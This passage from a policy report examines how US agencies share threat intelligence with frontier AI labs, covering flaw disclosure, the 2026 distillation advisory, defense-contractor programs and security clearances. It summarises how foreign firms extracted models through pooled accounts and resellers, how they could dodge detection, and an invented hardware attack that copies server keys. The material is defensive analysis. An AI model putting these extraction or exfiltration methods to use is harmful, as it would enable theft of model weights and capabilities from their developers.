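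These procedures would help a lab only indirectly, because requests go from one intelligence agency to another. A lab would need the FBI, for instance, to ask on its behalf. The directive also lets agencies leave out counterintelligence information, information that foreign governments shared with restrictions, and anything that identifies a source. A report about foreign spies in a lab's supply chain could easily count as counterintelligence information.

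One provision looks more promising for labs. If a raw, unevaluated report identifies a specific American target or a method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline with it. The tearline must label the source "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for believing the source, or "undetermined" if it has too little information to judge. A report naming a lab would seem to qualify, but the directive doesn't require anyone to give the tearline to the lab.

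A separate directive from July 2015 creates a "duty to warn" that covers only credible and specific threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. As FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains, the target can be a place of business, so an agency would normally have to warn a data center's operator of a plan to bomb it, but not of a plan to copy the model weights. Emptywheel's blog post *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised the question of digital threats when the directive came out. The directive's text suggests that a cyberattack would count only if it was likely to hurt people.

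Agencies can withhold a warning, even when lives are at stake, if giving it would unduly endanger sources or methods. They can also deliver one anonymously. FAS recounts how a CIA team in northern Iraq in 1995 warned an American missionary that Iranian agents planned to kill him. The team knocked on his door and claimed to be from the State Department.

Congress could extend the duty to warn to cover the theft of frontier models. The exception for protecting sources would probably have to stay, so agencies could still withhold many of the warnings labs most need. Requiring agencies to record each decision not to warn and report it to the intelligence committees might do more to change their habits.

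### The cost of more readers

Suppose 150 people read the tearline about the component, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking it, whether by talking, selling it or getting hacked. The chance that nobody leaks it in a year is 0.998<sup>150</sup>, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Over five years, that chance rises to about 78%.

The calculation assumes that the readers are independent, so that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely. In practice, people at the same lab may use the same badly secured file server or share a grievance against management. If leaks cluster and each person's own risk stays at 0.2%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is lower than 26%, but several leaks in the same year are more likely.

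The same formula gives very different results for the other versions. The numbers of readers here are also invented:

| Version | Readers | Yearly chance of at least one leak | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full classified briefing | 5 | 1% | The foreign service, its method and clues to the source |
| One-time read-in | 15 | 3% | The same, from memory and with less detail |
| Tearline | 150 | 26% | That US agencies suspect the component |
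| Technical indicators | 2,000 | 98% | Which files and addresses the agencies can recognize |
| Requirement with no reason | Anyone | Certain | That the government wants the component gone |

Sharing the tearline widely can be as safe as sharing the full briefing with a few people, because a leak of the tearline does less damage. If a leak of the full briefing would do 100 units of harm and a leak of the tearline 4, then giving five people the full briefing and giving 150 people the tearline both carry an expected harm of about 1 unit a year. This works only if the editing removes most of the harm. If only six people in the foreign service know about the component, naming it might be enough to get the agent caught.

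### Deciding whether to disclose a software flaw

The choice is harder if the foreign service gets in through a software flaw that the component's maker doesn't know about. Once the maker patches the flaw, no one can exploit it, including the NSA, which may want to use it against data centers abroad. The government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP ("equities" are the agencies' competing interests). Its current charter is *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017).

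Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the White House budget office, ODNI, the CIA, and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, serves as the board's secretariat. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the others have five business days to respond. If they can't agree, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reviews every flaw the government has kept secret once a year.

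The charter favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Its criteria fall into four groups:

- Defense: how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- Operations: how useful the flaw is for spying, law enforcement or military work, whether something else would do the job, and whether disclosure would expose a source.
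- Commerce: how the government's relations with companies would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- International relations: how other countries would react.

In the invented case, the defensive argument for disclosure is strong because an adversary is already using the flaw against a product that American labs depend on. But disclosure could expose the agent. The charter allows for outcomes in between, such as giving some organizations a way to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or informing the maker indirectly. The agency might arrange for an outside researcher to find and report the flaw.

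Sensitive operations and agreements with partners can restrict what the board may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside group to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The process also doesn't cover badly configured systems or the misuse of a product's normal features, both of which attackers commonly use to get into company networks.

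Very little is public about the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, including 29 new submissions and 10 older ones that the government had reconsidered. The intelligence agencies don't collect data on how many of these the makers later patched, so that number is unknown. No later count of disclosures appears to be public.

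The public figures also leave out the number of flaws the government kept secret. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Congress receives a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number excluded from it. The 39 disclosures could therefore be nearly everything the agencies found or a small share of it. In 2015 the NSA said it had released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the rest were.

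### What changes when AI finds the flaws

The VEP dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks or months. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret because AI is now finding so many. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

An agency can safely keep a software flaw secret only while nobody else finds it. A 2017 RAND study of one private stockpile estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of its flaws each year. At that rate, they would find 16% within three years. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year (a hypothetical figure), they would find 88%. The government would then be leaving its own companies exposed for a short-lived advantage, and an annual review of which flaws to keep secret would be much too slow.

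When flaws are abundant, an agency has less reason to keep any one of them secret, because it can find another. But disclosing one also helps defenders less, because attackers can find others too. And ten agencies can discuss a few dozen flaws a year, but not thousands.

However, the number of flaws is a poor measure of danger. The security firm VulnCheck found that, in the first half of 2026, attackers were as likely to exploit flaws found by AI as other flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. The board could probably handle most flaws with a general rule that ordinary ones go straight to the maker, and save its meetings for the few that matter most.

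Government agencies also have less control over who learns of a flaw first. OpenAI's disclosure plan leaves that decision to the people who maintain the software (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). In response to the growing number of flaws that AI finds, the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching them (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that officials had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first.

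### When the adviser also wants to break in

If a lab reports an unpatched flaw to a clearinghouse that includes the NSA, the NSA could exploit it. The agency both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same products. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016.

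The best-known failure involves EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to former employees who spoke to the *Washington Post*, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to cripple computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An AI lab running Windows during those five years would have been open to anyone else who found the same flaw, and the government's best defensive experts could not have warned the lab.

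The conflict also affects how far a lab can trust an instruction that comes without a reason. The unexplained tables in DES turned out to make the cipher stronger. But in 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output and so break encryption that relied on it. NIST withdrew the generator after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened that suspicion. A lab told to install a component for secret reasons would therefore have grounds for both trust and doubt.

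Separating the two jobs completely would deprive defenders of help from people who break into networks for a living, who are unusually good at spotting weak defenses. The NSA has also disclosed valuable flaws that it could have exploited itself. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about one that let attackers make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company.

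A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. The NSA could promise in writing not to use anything it learned while helping a lab, including flaws the lab disclosed, and to report those flaws to the product's maker within a few days. An inspector general could check this against the agency's records. The promise wouldn't cover flaws the NSA had found on its own, so a lab still couldn't be sure the agency was telling it everything.

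### The September advisory on distillation

The NSA, FBI and CISA shared their warning about Chinese distillation as widely as possible by publishing it on 8 September 2026. The advisory lists the American models that each of six companies targeted and the abilities it wanted to copy. Moonshot AI distilled 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

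It also describes the methods. The companies shared pools of paid accounts and hid the source of their requests by sending them through resellers known as "transfer stations". Some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The agencies also published warning signs that a lab could have started looking for the same day. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists some of them, such as accounts that run day and night and new accounts that reach maximum use immediately.

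The agencies were much less forthcoming about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed or coordinated them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also contrasted the advisory's precise description of technique with its cautious attribution. The phrase could rest on an intercepted conversation in Beijing or on an assumption that officials there must have noticed. Readers can't tell which, and if there was an intercept, the agencies would have wanted to hide it.

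Much of the advisory's technical detail probably came from the labs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had already described two things that appear in the advisory, the prompts about hidden reasoning and how MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that Anthropic had also passed its findings to the government. The agencies could publish such details without endangering a spy, because the accused companies already knew Anthropic had seen them.

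The advisory was therefore more useful to some developers than to others. Anthropic would have learned little from it about attacks on Claude, but a smaller company could learn what to look for, and each lab could see how the same firms had approached its competitors. It was also slow. The public warning with the technical details came more than four months after the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The White House's proposals at that time included sharing intelligence with AI companies, according to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*.

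The accused companies could read the advisory too, and they can try to avoid detection by letting new accounts build up gradually and leaving them idle at night. The agencies also recommended that labs secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, which works best if the suspects don't know to check. Publishing this probably did less harm than it might have, because the advisory describes these companies as already testing the quality of the answers they get. But honest customers with heavy workloads now have a reason to wonder whether a lab is secretly giving them worse answers.

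An equally detailed advisory about the theft of model weights would be harder to write. Distillation leaves a record in the lab's logs, which the lab can share. The agencies would be more likely to learn about a planned theft from inside the foreign intelligence service, so they might have to remove the details that would persuade a lab to act.

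## The defense contractors' threat-sharing program as a test

The Pentagon has faced the same problem since 2008, when it began sharing intelligence about foreign hackers with defense contractors. Its voluntary Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program has about 1,300 member companies. "Defense industrial base" is the government's name for the companies that design, make and maintain military equipment. NSPM-11 also uses defense contractors as its model, since the partnerships it offers AI labs may include technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". The program's record is some of the best evidence on whether sharing intelligence makes companies safer, although no public study appears to have measured that directly.

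### From 16 companies to 1,300

The program started with 16 companies, according to ExecutiveGov. In May 2012 the Pentagon put it on a formal legal basis in Part 236 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which still governs it. Later rules let in many more companies:

| Rule | Who could join | Companies eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Contractors with a facility clearance that could also store classified information | 2,650 |
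| 2015 | All contractors with a facility clearance | 8,500, rising to 12,000 by 2022 |
| 2024 | Any contractor whose own unclassified systems handle protected defense information | 80,000 |

The Pentagon had two main reasons for the 2024 change. By 2022, 45% of applications came from ineligible contractors, up from 10% in 2016. Officials also worried that hackers could reach military secrets through small suppliers with little money for security.

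Few of the newly eligible companies have joined. The Department of Defense (2024) forecast 1,780 members in the first year under the new rule, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 by the ninth. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reported 1,300 members in May 2026, just after the second year ended. That is about half the forecast and 1.6% of the eligible companies. The program had briefly stopped admitting new members, which may explain part of the gap, but the forecast was also optimistic. It assumed about 800 new members a year, when only 266 companies, including ineligible ones, had applied in 2022.

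### What members give and get

The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs the program day to day. A company applies online. Once the Pentagon confirms that the company is eligible, the company can read the framework agreement, a standard contract between the government and each member. During the 2024 rulemaking, one commenter asked the Pentagon to publish the agreement so companies could check the terms before applying. The Pentagon replied that fact sheets were already available. Members promise to use the threat data only for defense and to keep it inside the program.

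Most of the information goes through an unclassified web portal, from which members can download reports or feed data straight into their own security software. Some of this information comes from classified reports that DC3 has downgraded. Members with clearances can also get classified reports, which explain more about who is attacking and why. To receive these electronically, a company needs an NSA-administered account for encryption equipment and access to the Pentagon's secure communications systems.

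In return, members can voluntarily report suspicious activity. Suppose a company that makes naval radars receives a phishing email that nobody opens. It can send the email to DC3, whose analysts compare it with other intelligence and warn the other members without naming the company. According to DC3, law enforcement agencies learn who sent a voluntary report only if the company consents. The program's director, Terry Kalka, told Host that this anonymity has built trust with members.

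The NSA runs a separate set of free services through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which it set up in 2020. A company qualifies if it has a Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information. An official at the center told ClearanceJobs that the work is "entirely voluntary" and that each partner signs a non-disclosure agreement with the NSA. One service stops a company's computers from connecting to malicious web domains. Another runs automated attacks on the company's network to find weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reports that this service found 50,000 weaknesses at 200 contractors, and that 80% of companies in the defense industrial base are small businesses, which often have very few IT staff.

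Since 2024, DC3 has similarly given contractors the option of letting vetted researchers look for flaws in their internet-facing systems, according to *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners* (Collins, 2026).

### What contractors cannot refuse

People often confuse the sharing program with two duties that the Pentagon writes into many of its contracts:

| | What the contractor does | Required? | Who sees or checks it |
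|---|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | Receives warnings and may send reports | No | DC3, which hides the company's name from other members |
| Incident reporting | Reports a relevant breach within 72 hours of finding it | Yes, by contract | DC3, other agencies and law enforcement |
| Security controls | Protects sensitive information with a set list of measures | Yes, by contract | For now, mainly the contractor itself |

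The Pentagon had good reason to make reporting mandatory. In the year to May 2013, hackers linked to China broke into companies working for the US military's transport command at least 20 times, but the command found out about only two of the intrusions. The Department of Defense (2016) completed a rule that required contractors to report incidents and let more companies join the voluntary program.

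The Pentagon checks the security controls through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Level 1 has 15 basic practices. Level 2, for companies that handle more sensitive unclassified information, has 110 requirements. Level 3 adds further protections for critical programs. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has been able to require self-assessments in new contracts.

CMMC's second phase was due to give outside assessors a much bigger role in November 2026. But on 13 July the Pentagon suspended it with immediate effect, according to Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers may require only self-assessments for now.

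Contractors must still have the controls in place and report incidents. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* notes that the Justice Department can still bring fraud cases against companies that don't comply. The Pentagon asked industry to submit ideas by 14 August for reforming the scheme. Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* counts the pause as the latest of several since 2019.

These duties make the program harder to use as evidence for voluntary standards. Its members join voluntarily, but their contracts already require them to protect certain information and report breaches. A lab with no government contracts would receive the warnings without either duty, and the program's record can't show how well that would work.

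### How much the secret data added

The clearest test of whether classified data helps took place in 2011. The NSA gave three internet carriers its "signatures", patterns that identify malicious code or suspicious network behavior. The carriers used them to filter traffic bound for 15 to 20 defense contractors (accounts differ on the number). They quarantined malicious emails and diverted connections away from dangerous sites. The NSA said it would not monitor the contractors' networks directly, but some Justice Department officials worried about breaking privacy law, according to EPIC, a privacy group that sued for records of the project.

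About halfway through the 90-day trial, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had revealed hundreds of new signatures and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, Miles reports in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. A later review by Carnegie Mellon University and the Pentagon was much less favorable. It found that the trial detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of which were detected using NSA data that the companies didn't already have, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of a *Washington Post* report.

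The two accounts may measure different things. One hacking campaign can involve hundreds of emails, and the companies' own data might have stopped many of the intrusions Lynn mentioned. The review's measure is more useful because it shows what the NSA added. But 52 cases is a small sample. If the cases were independent, the NSA's true share could plausibly be from under 1% to about 13%.

The trial also included large companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which spend heavily on security and probably knew about most threats already. The review found that companies with weaker defenses could benefit more. Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, conceded that the sharing had some early shortcomings but said officials had learned from them, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD*.

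The Department of Homeland Security took over dealings with the carriers in January 2012, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). The following year, President Obama ordered the department to extend the scheme to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that the expansion had been slow. By spring 2014, the scheme served 40 organizations in three sectors, through only two working providers. Security vetting for a new provider could take eight months.

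The quality of the data was another problem. The department sent providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider told the inspectors that some were redundant and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. The department couldn't tell whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the scheme.

*National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024) reports that the NSA's web-domain service had blocked 4 billion suspicious connections by November 2024. Indicators from the NSA accounted for more than 140 million of these, or about 3.5%, close to the 3.8% share in 2011. The similarity is probably a coincidence, and counting blocks is a crude way to measure value. One infected laptop might try to reach the same criminal website thousands of times a day, while a foreign spy's tool might contact its controller only once a week, yet blocking that one contact could be worth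 more than all the other blocks.

Kalka gives a much more favorable number for DC3's program, telling Host that 95% of its threat data is unique compared with commercial sources. He was recruiting members at the time, but his claim doesn't contradict the 2011 review. The review measured how many detections depended on government data, while Kalka described how much of the data was new. A list of 1,000 addresses that no company has seen before would be entirely unique, but it wouldn't help a company that is never attacked from any of them.

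Comparing breaches at similar companies inside and outside the program would provide better evidence. The Pentagon would have trouble making even a rough comparison. In 2024 it said the program had no access to companies' certification levels or assessment scores, so its managers couldn't see whether members' security was improving.

Sharing can also stop for reasons unrelated to the companies. The Washington Times (2024) reported on a different program, in which CISA automatically sends threat indicators to organizations. The number of indicators fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about the system.

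### What would carry over to AI labs

Some labs could already use these services. Infosecurity Magazine includes AI firms whose models the Pentagon is adopting among its examples of companies in the defense industrial base. Qualifying for the NSA's services is easier than joining DC3's program, which requires a company to own or operate a system that handles protected defense information. A lab that sells the Pentagon access to a model through another company's cloud might not have such a system.

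A lab doesn't have to be a contractor to become a partner under NSPM-11, a White House memorandum. But the memorandum permits contractor-style support without requiring it, and a lab that received none could not sue to get it. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. A lab that lost its contracts might also lose access to the contractor services, even though foreign spies would be just as interested in its weights. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason for one.

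Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A warning that "a member found an intruder on its email server" could refer to any of 1,300 defense companies. If only six companies train frontier models, a warning about an intruder in a training cluster could refer only to one of those six, and staff who talk to friends at rival labs could quickly work out which. A lab might therefore hold back a report to avoid alarming its customers. DC3 could delay the warning or remove details, but either change would make it less useful.

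Companies that share threat data also rely on a separate law that shields them from some lawsuits. A temporary extension keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking Congress to renew the law until 2035.

The low membership rate is probably weak evidence about whether labs would join. Most of the 80,000 eligible contractors are small, and many have nobody with time to read threat reports. RAND's *Unclassified and Secure* proposed a program to protect the networks of small contractors that lack security expertise and tools. Such a program would help them more than a longer list of suspicious addresses. Frontier labs have large security teams and a strong interest in knowing who is targeting them, so the 16 companies that joined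 in 2008 are a closer comparison.

That comparison also suggests that labs would gain less from the NSA's technical data than a small manufacturer would, since the data in the 2011 trial included little that large contractors didn't already know. However, the trial tested signatures, which catch only tools that somebody has already identified. It didn't test whether a briefing about a foreign service's plans would persuade a company to spend more on security. Mitch and colleagues thought such strategic intelligence was the agencies' main advantage, so the poor result for signatures is only weak evidence against briefing labs.

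The mandatory parts of the defense system would work poorly for AI labs without changes, because they protect the Pentagon's information and a lab's model weights usually contain none. If a thief copied the weights from a server that held no defense information, the 72-hour rule would probably not apply, even if the lab had a large Pentagon contract. Similarly, under CMMC, a lab could keep military documents on a small, well-protected network, meet all 110 requirements there, and leave the servers that train its models outside the assessment.

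### Security as a condition of sale

Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 could close part of that gap. It directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for procuring AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section covers insider threats, tampering and the theft of AI systems. It calls for stricter security where a theft would do more damage to national security, and it directs the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as CMMC.

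When the Congressional Research Service summarized the act in April 2026, section 1513 was an instruction to write requirements. Those requirements don't bind a lab until the Pentagon puts them in the lab's contract. If the Pentagon did so while external CMMC assessments were suspended, it might have to either rely on labs' self-assessments or set up a separate system of checks.

A Pentagon contract with a cleared lab could also include a design basis threat, which is a classified description of the attacker that the lab's model must be safe from. The Pentagon already gives cleared contractors classified specifications for weapons. This may be the easiest way to try a secret baseline, since the government would be setting terms for its own purchases and wouldn't need a new regulator.

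It would work only if the requirements covered every copy of the weights. Otherwise, a lab might guard the Pentagon's copy closely but keep the same weights on less secure commercial servers, and a thief would target those servers. Covering every copy would cost far more. If the lab earned $200 million a year from the Pentagon and the extra security cost $500 million a year (both figures are invented), it would save money by giving up the contract, unless better security also won it other customers or prevented expensive thefts.

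## Running a cleared security program inside an AI company

Before a lab could read a classified design basis threat in a contract it had signed, the government would have to approve the company, several of its managers and the place where it kept the file. Thousands of defense contractors have gone through this process under 32 CFR Part 117. But they usually need classified information to build something for the government, whereas a lab would need it to protect its own commercial servers. Most of the engineers who run those servers would not be allowed to read it.

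### Getting the company approved

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the lab must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the government's online text of the rule. A lab does not qualify just because it wants to know who is spying on it. A business also can't get clearances for its staff on speculation, according to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a recruitment site's guide.

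Sponsorship can begin while a company is still bidding for work. The rule mentions agreements as well as contracts, so a partnership under NSPM-11 might qualify. If the government made a classified baseline binding, it would presumably have to sponsor every lab the baseline covered, including labs that don't sell to the government.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes most facility clearance applications. It handles 1,500 to 1,700 a year and returned 67% of them as incomplete, according to December 2025 figures cited in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A big lab's lawyers should be less likely to submit an incomplete application, although a company with dozens of investors has more to explain.

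The lab must also appoint security officials, normally US citizens, who hold clearances at the same level as the company:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the site.
- The facility security officer runs the program from day to day.
- The insider threat official looks for staff who might misuse their access.

One person can do the last two jobs, so a startup could need only two officials. A lab that wants to keep classified files on a computer also needs someone to manage that system's security.

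According to the eCFR, the senior official must "make decisions based on classified threat reporting" and can't pass accountability for the site to a deputy. This would be useful for a security baseline because someone with real power in the company would have to read about the threat and act on it.

Other directors and executives with influence over the company must either get clearances or accept a formal exclusion, in which the board certifies that they won't see classified information and can't interfere with classified work. Under a related regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the government can also exclude a parent company if a subsidiary does all the classified work. A small cleared subsidiary would work well for a contract to analyze satellite images but badly for a security baseline, because the parent would still own the weights and the servers, and its managers couldn't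 learn what they were defending against.

### Foreign owners

Applicants must declare their foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. According to the eCFR, a company that the government finds to be under foreign ownership, control or influence is ineligible until it puts protective measures in place. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a foreign government owns part of the company and what security agreements the United States has with the country concerned.

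The measures required to limit a foreign owner's influence depend on how much power the owner has. A board resolution may be enough for an investor with a small stake and no right to choose a director. An owner with effective control may have to accept a special security agreement, which puts cleared US citizens on the board and restricts the owner's contact with the company. Under a stricter proxy agreement, US citizens vote the owner's shares. According to ISOO, the office that oversees the government's classification system, a company with a special security agreement may also have to wait for separate consent from the agency that controls the most sensitive intelligence.

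Frontier labs raise money from all over the world. OpenAI's investors, for example, include SoftBank of Japan. A passive minority stake would probably add paperwork without preventing a clearance, but a lab has to report significant changes in ownership, so a large funding round could lead to another review of its foreign ownership.

### The room and the routine

A lab with a facility clearance needs separate government approval to store classified material. For an ordinary Secret document, it may need little more than an approved safe. Reports on foreign hacking units are often harder to store, because many contain "sensitive compartmented information", the category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Staff can handle this only in an accredited room with soundproofed walls, alarms and controlled entry, and they have to leave their phones outside. An agency must sponsor and accredit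 the room, so a lab can't build one before it has a use for it. It may be able to borrow another contractor's room or read the material in a government office.

*32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020) requires cleared staff to take security training and report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. Ordinary dealings with a foreign colleague generally wouldn't need to be reported, but a close friendship might. The government also runs continuous automated checks on about 984,000 people in industry. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new program, and that companies can't reliably predict how long it will take to resolve.

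DCSA is supposed to inspect cleared companies regularly, but it completed only about a third of the required reviews in fiscal 2023, according to *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, a summary of GAO's work. For each year a review was delayed, inspectors found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. Even an on-time inspection would mainly cover how the lab protected the government's secrets, not its own model weights.

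### How long it takes

DCSA's latest averages for people in industry, which ClearanceJobs reported, show where the time goes:

| Stage | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

PAC's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, from the interagency council in charge of reforming the system, gives shorter times of 92 days for a Secret clearance and 205 for Top Secret, but these figures cover the whole government and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO also warns about the quality of the data, citing a 2023 review which found that several intelligence organizations had not recorded their processing times accurately. A lab planning its staffing should use the slower figures.

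DCSA's backlog fell 56% between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000 open investigations, according to PAC's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. Demand for new investigations began to rise in February 2026.

In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA also says AI is reducing background checks from "months to hours". This would help less than it sounds, because officials now spend longer deciding whether to grant a clearance than investigating. If the average Top Secret investigation took one day instead of 97, the whole process would still take 147 days unless AI also sped up the decisions.

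Some people can start sooner with preliminary approval. Agencies issued more than 144,000 of these approvals in 2025, saving an estimated 132 days per case, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another recruitment site's guide. DCSA can also give companies interim approval, but it doesn't publish a processing time for facility clearances, and Jones quotes it as "unable to provide a timeline". A lab with no cleared staff should probably allow most of a year.

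### Lighter routes

A lab that needs to read only one document has several ways to avoid the full process:

| Route | What the lab needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limited facility clearance | An agency that shows a compelling need and accepts the risk in writing | Covers one narrow purpose |
| Homeland Security program for critical infrastructure | Acceptance into the program and clearances for a few staff | Other agencies need not treat it as a facility clearance |
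| Briefing on government premises | Cleared staff who can travel | The lab cannot keep the document |
| One-time read-in | An agency willing to brief an uncleared person | No access to later updates |

The Homeland Security program is the most interesting of these for labs, because it exists to share classified information about cyber threats with private companies. The department does much of the facility security officer's work. AI is not one of the official critical infrastructure sectors, but a lab could plausibly qualify under information technology.

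Reading on government premises would work better for a design basis threat than for urgent warnings, since the threat description might change only once a year. The lab's security chief could spend a day reading it and come back when the government revised it. However, nobody can remember sixty pages of technical detail, and the chief's notes would be classified, so the government would have to keep those too.

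### Turning a secret into an instruction

None of these routes lets the security chief explain the threat to the lab's engineers. Under the definition in eCFR, even an engineer who needed to know would first have to get a clearance and sign a secrecy agreement. Paraphrasing doesn't help, because a paraphrase of classified information is still classified. The lab would need the government to tell it which statements were safe, or an official to review its instructions before release.

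In an invented example, a foreign intelligence service has recruited technicians at a company that maintains data center cooling systems. On night shifts, they attach a tiny device to a server's management port, a socket that lets administrators control the machine even when it is switched off. The next time the server restarts, the device copies the server's encryption keys and hides them in the routine health data that servers send to their manufacturer.

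The lab's three cleared employees read this in a secure room and work out four countermeasures. They remove every reference to the threat and send the resulting instructions to the agency. The reviewer approves three but rejects the fourth, a limit on health data, because a spy who heard about it would know that someone had discovered the trick.

| What the cleared team knows | What the engineers receive | How it could go wrong |
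|---|---|---|
| Cooling technicians attach the device | Two employees must accompany all visitors near the servers | Managers exempt cooling technicians, who come every day and have no reason to touch a server |
| The device works while the server is off | Raise an alarm when anything connects to a management port | The engineers run the alarm on the server itself, so it is off too |
| The device copies keys during a restart | Withhold the keys after any suspicious restart | The engineers treat planned restarts as safe |
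| The keys leave in health data | Nothing | The channel stays open |

The engineers could follow all three instructions in good faith and the attack would still succeed. Without the whole story, they also couldn't spot anything the cleared team had missed, such as another socket with the same weakness or the fact that the same company maintains the backup generators.

An engineer with fifty tasks may also leave an unexplained one until last, and the chief can't write the reason in the task list. The cleared team can't paste a description of the threat into the lab's own AI assistant for ideas unless the assistant runs on an approved classified system. If someone did, the lab might have to find and clean every machine that had stored the text.

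The best solution is to give clearances to some of the people who build the defenses. A cleared engineer on the alarm team would notice immediately that the alarm couldn't run on the server. The engineer still couldn't tell the others why, but could tell them to put it on separate hardware, which is a much better instruction than the original.

The agency could also describe what the attacker can do without releasing the intelligence behind it. For example, it could let the lab tell engineers to assume that someone might spend ten minutes alone with any server, even one that is switched off. That assumption would be a small, unclassified piece of a design basis threat. Like the safeguards information at nuclear plants, it would let people without clearances work out their own solution. Some agencies would resist because it reveals more than a list of controls does.

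Testing could catch remaining mistakes. A cleared team could try the attack on a spare server and report whether the alarm went off. If it didn't, the engineers would need to know enough about the test to fix the alarm, so the agency would have to decide how much of the result they could see.

### What the labs already have

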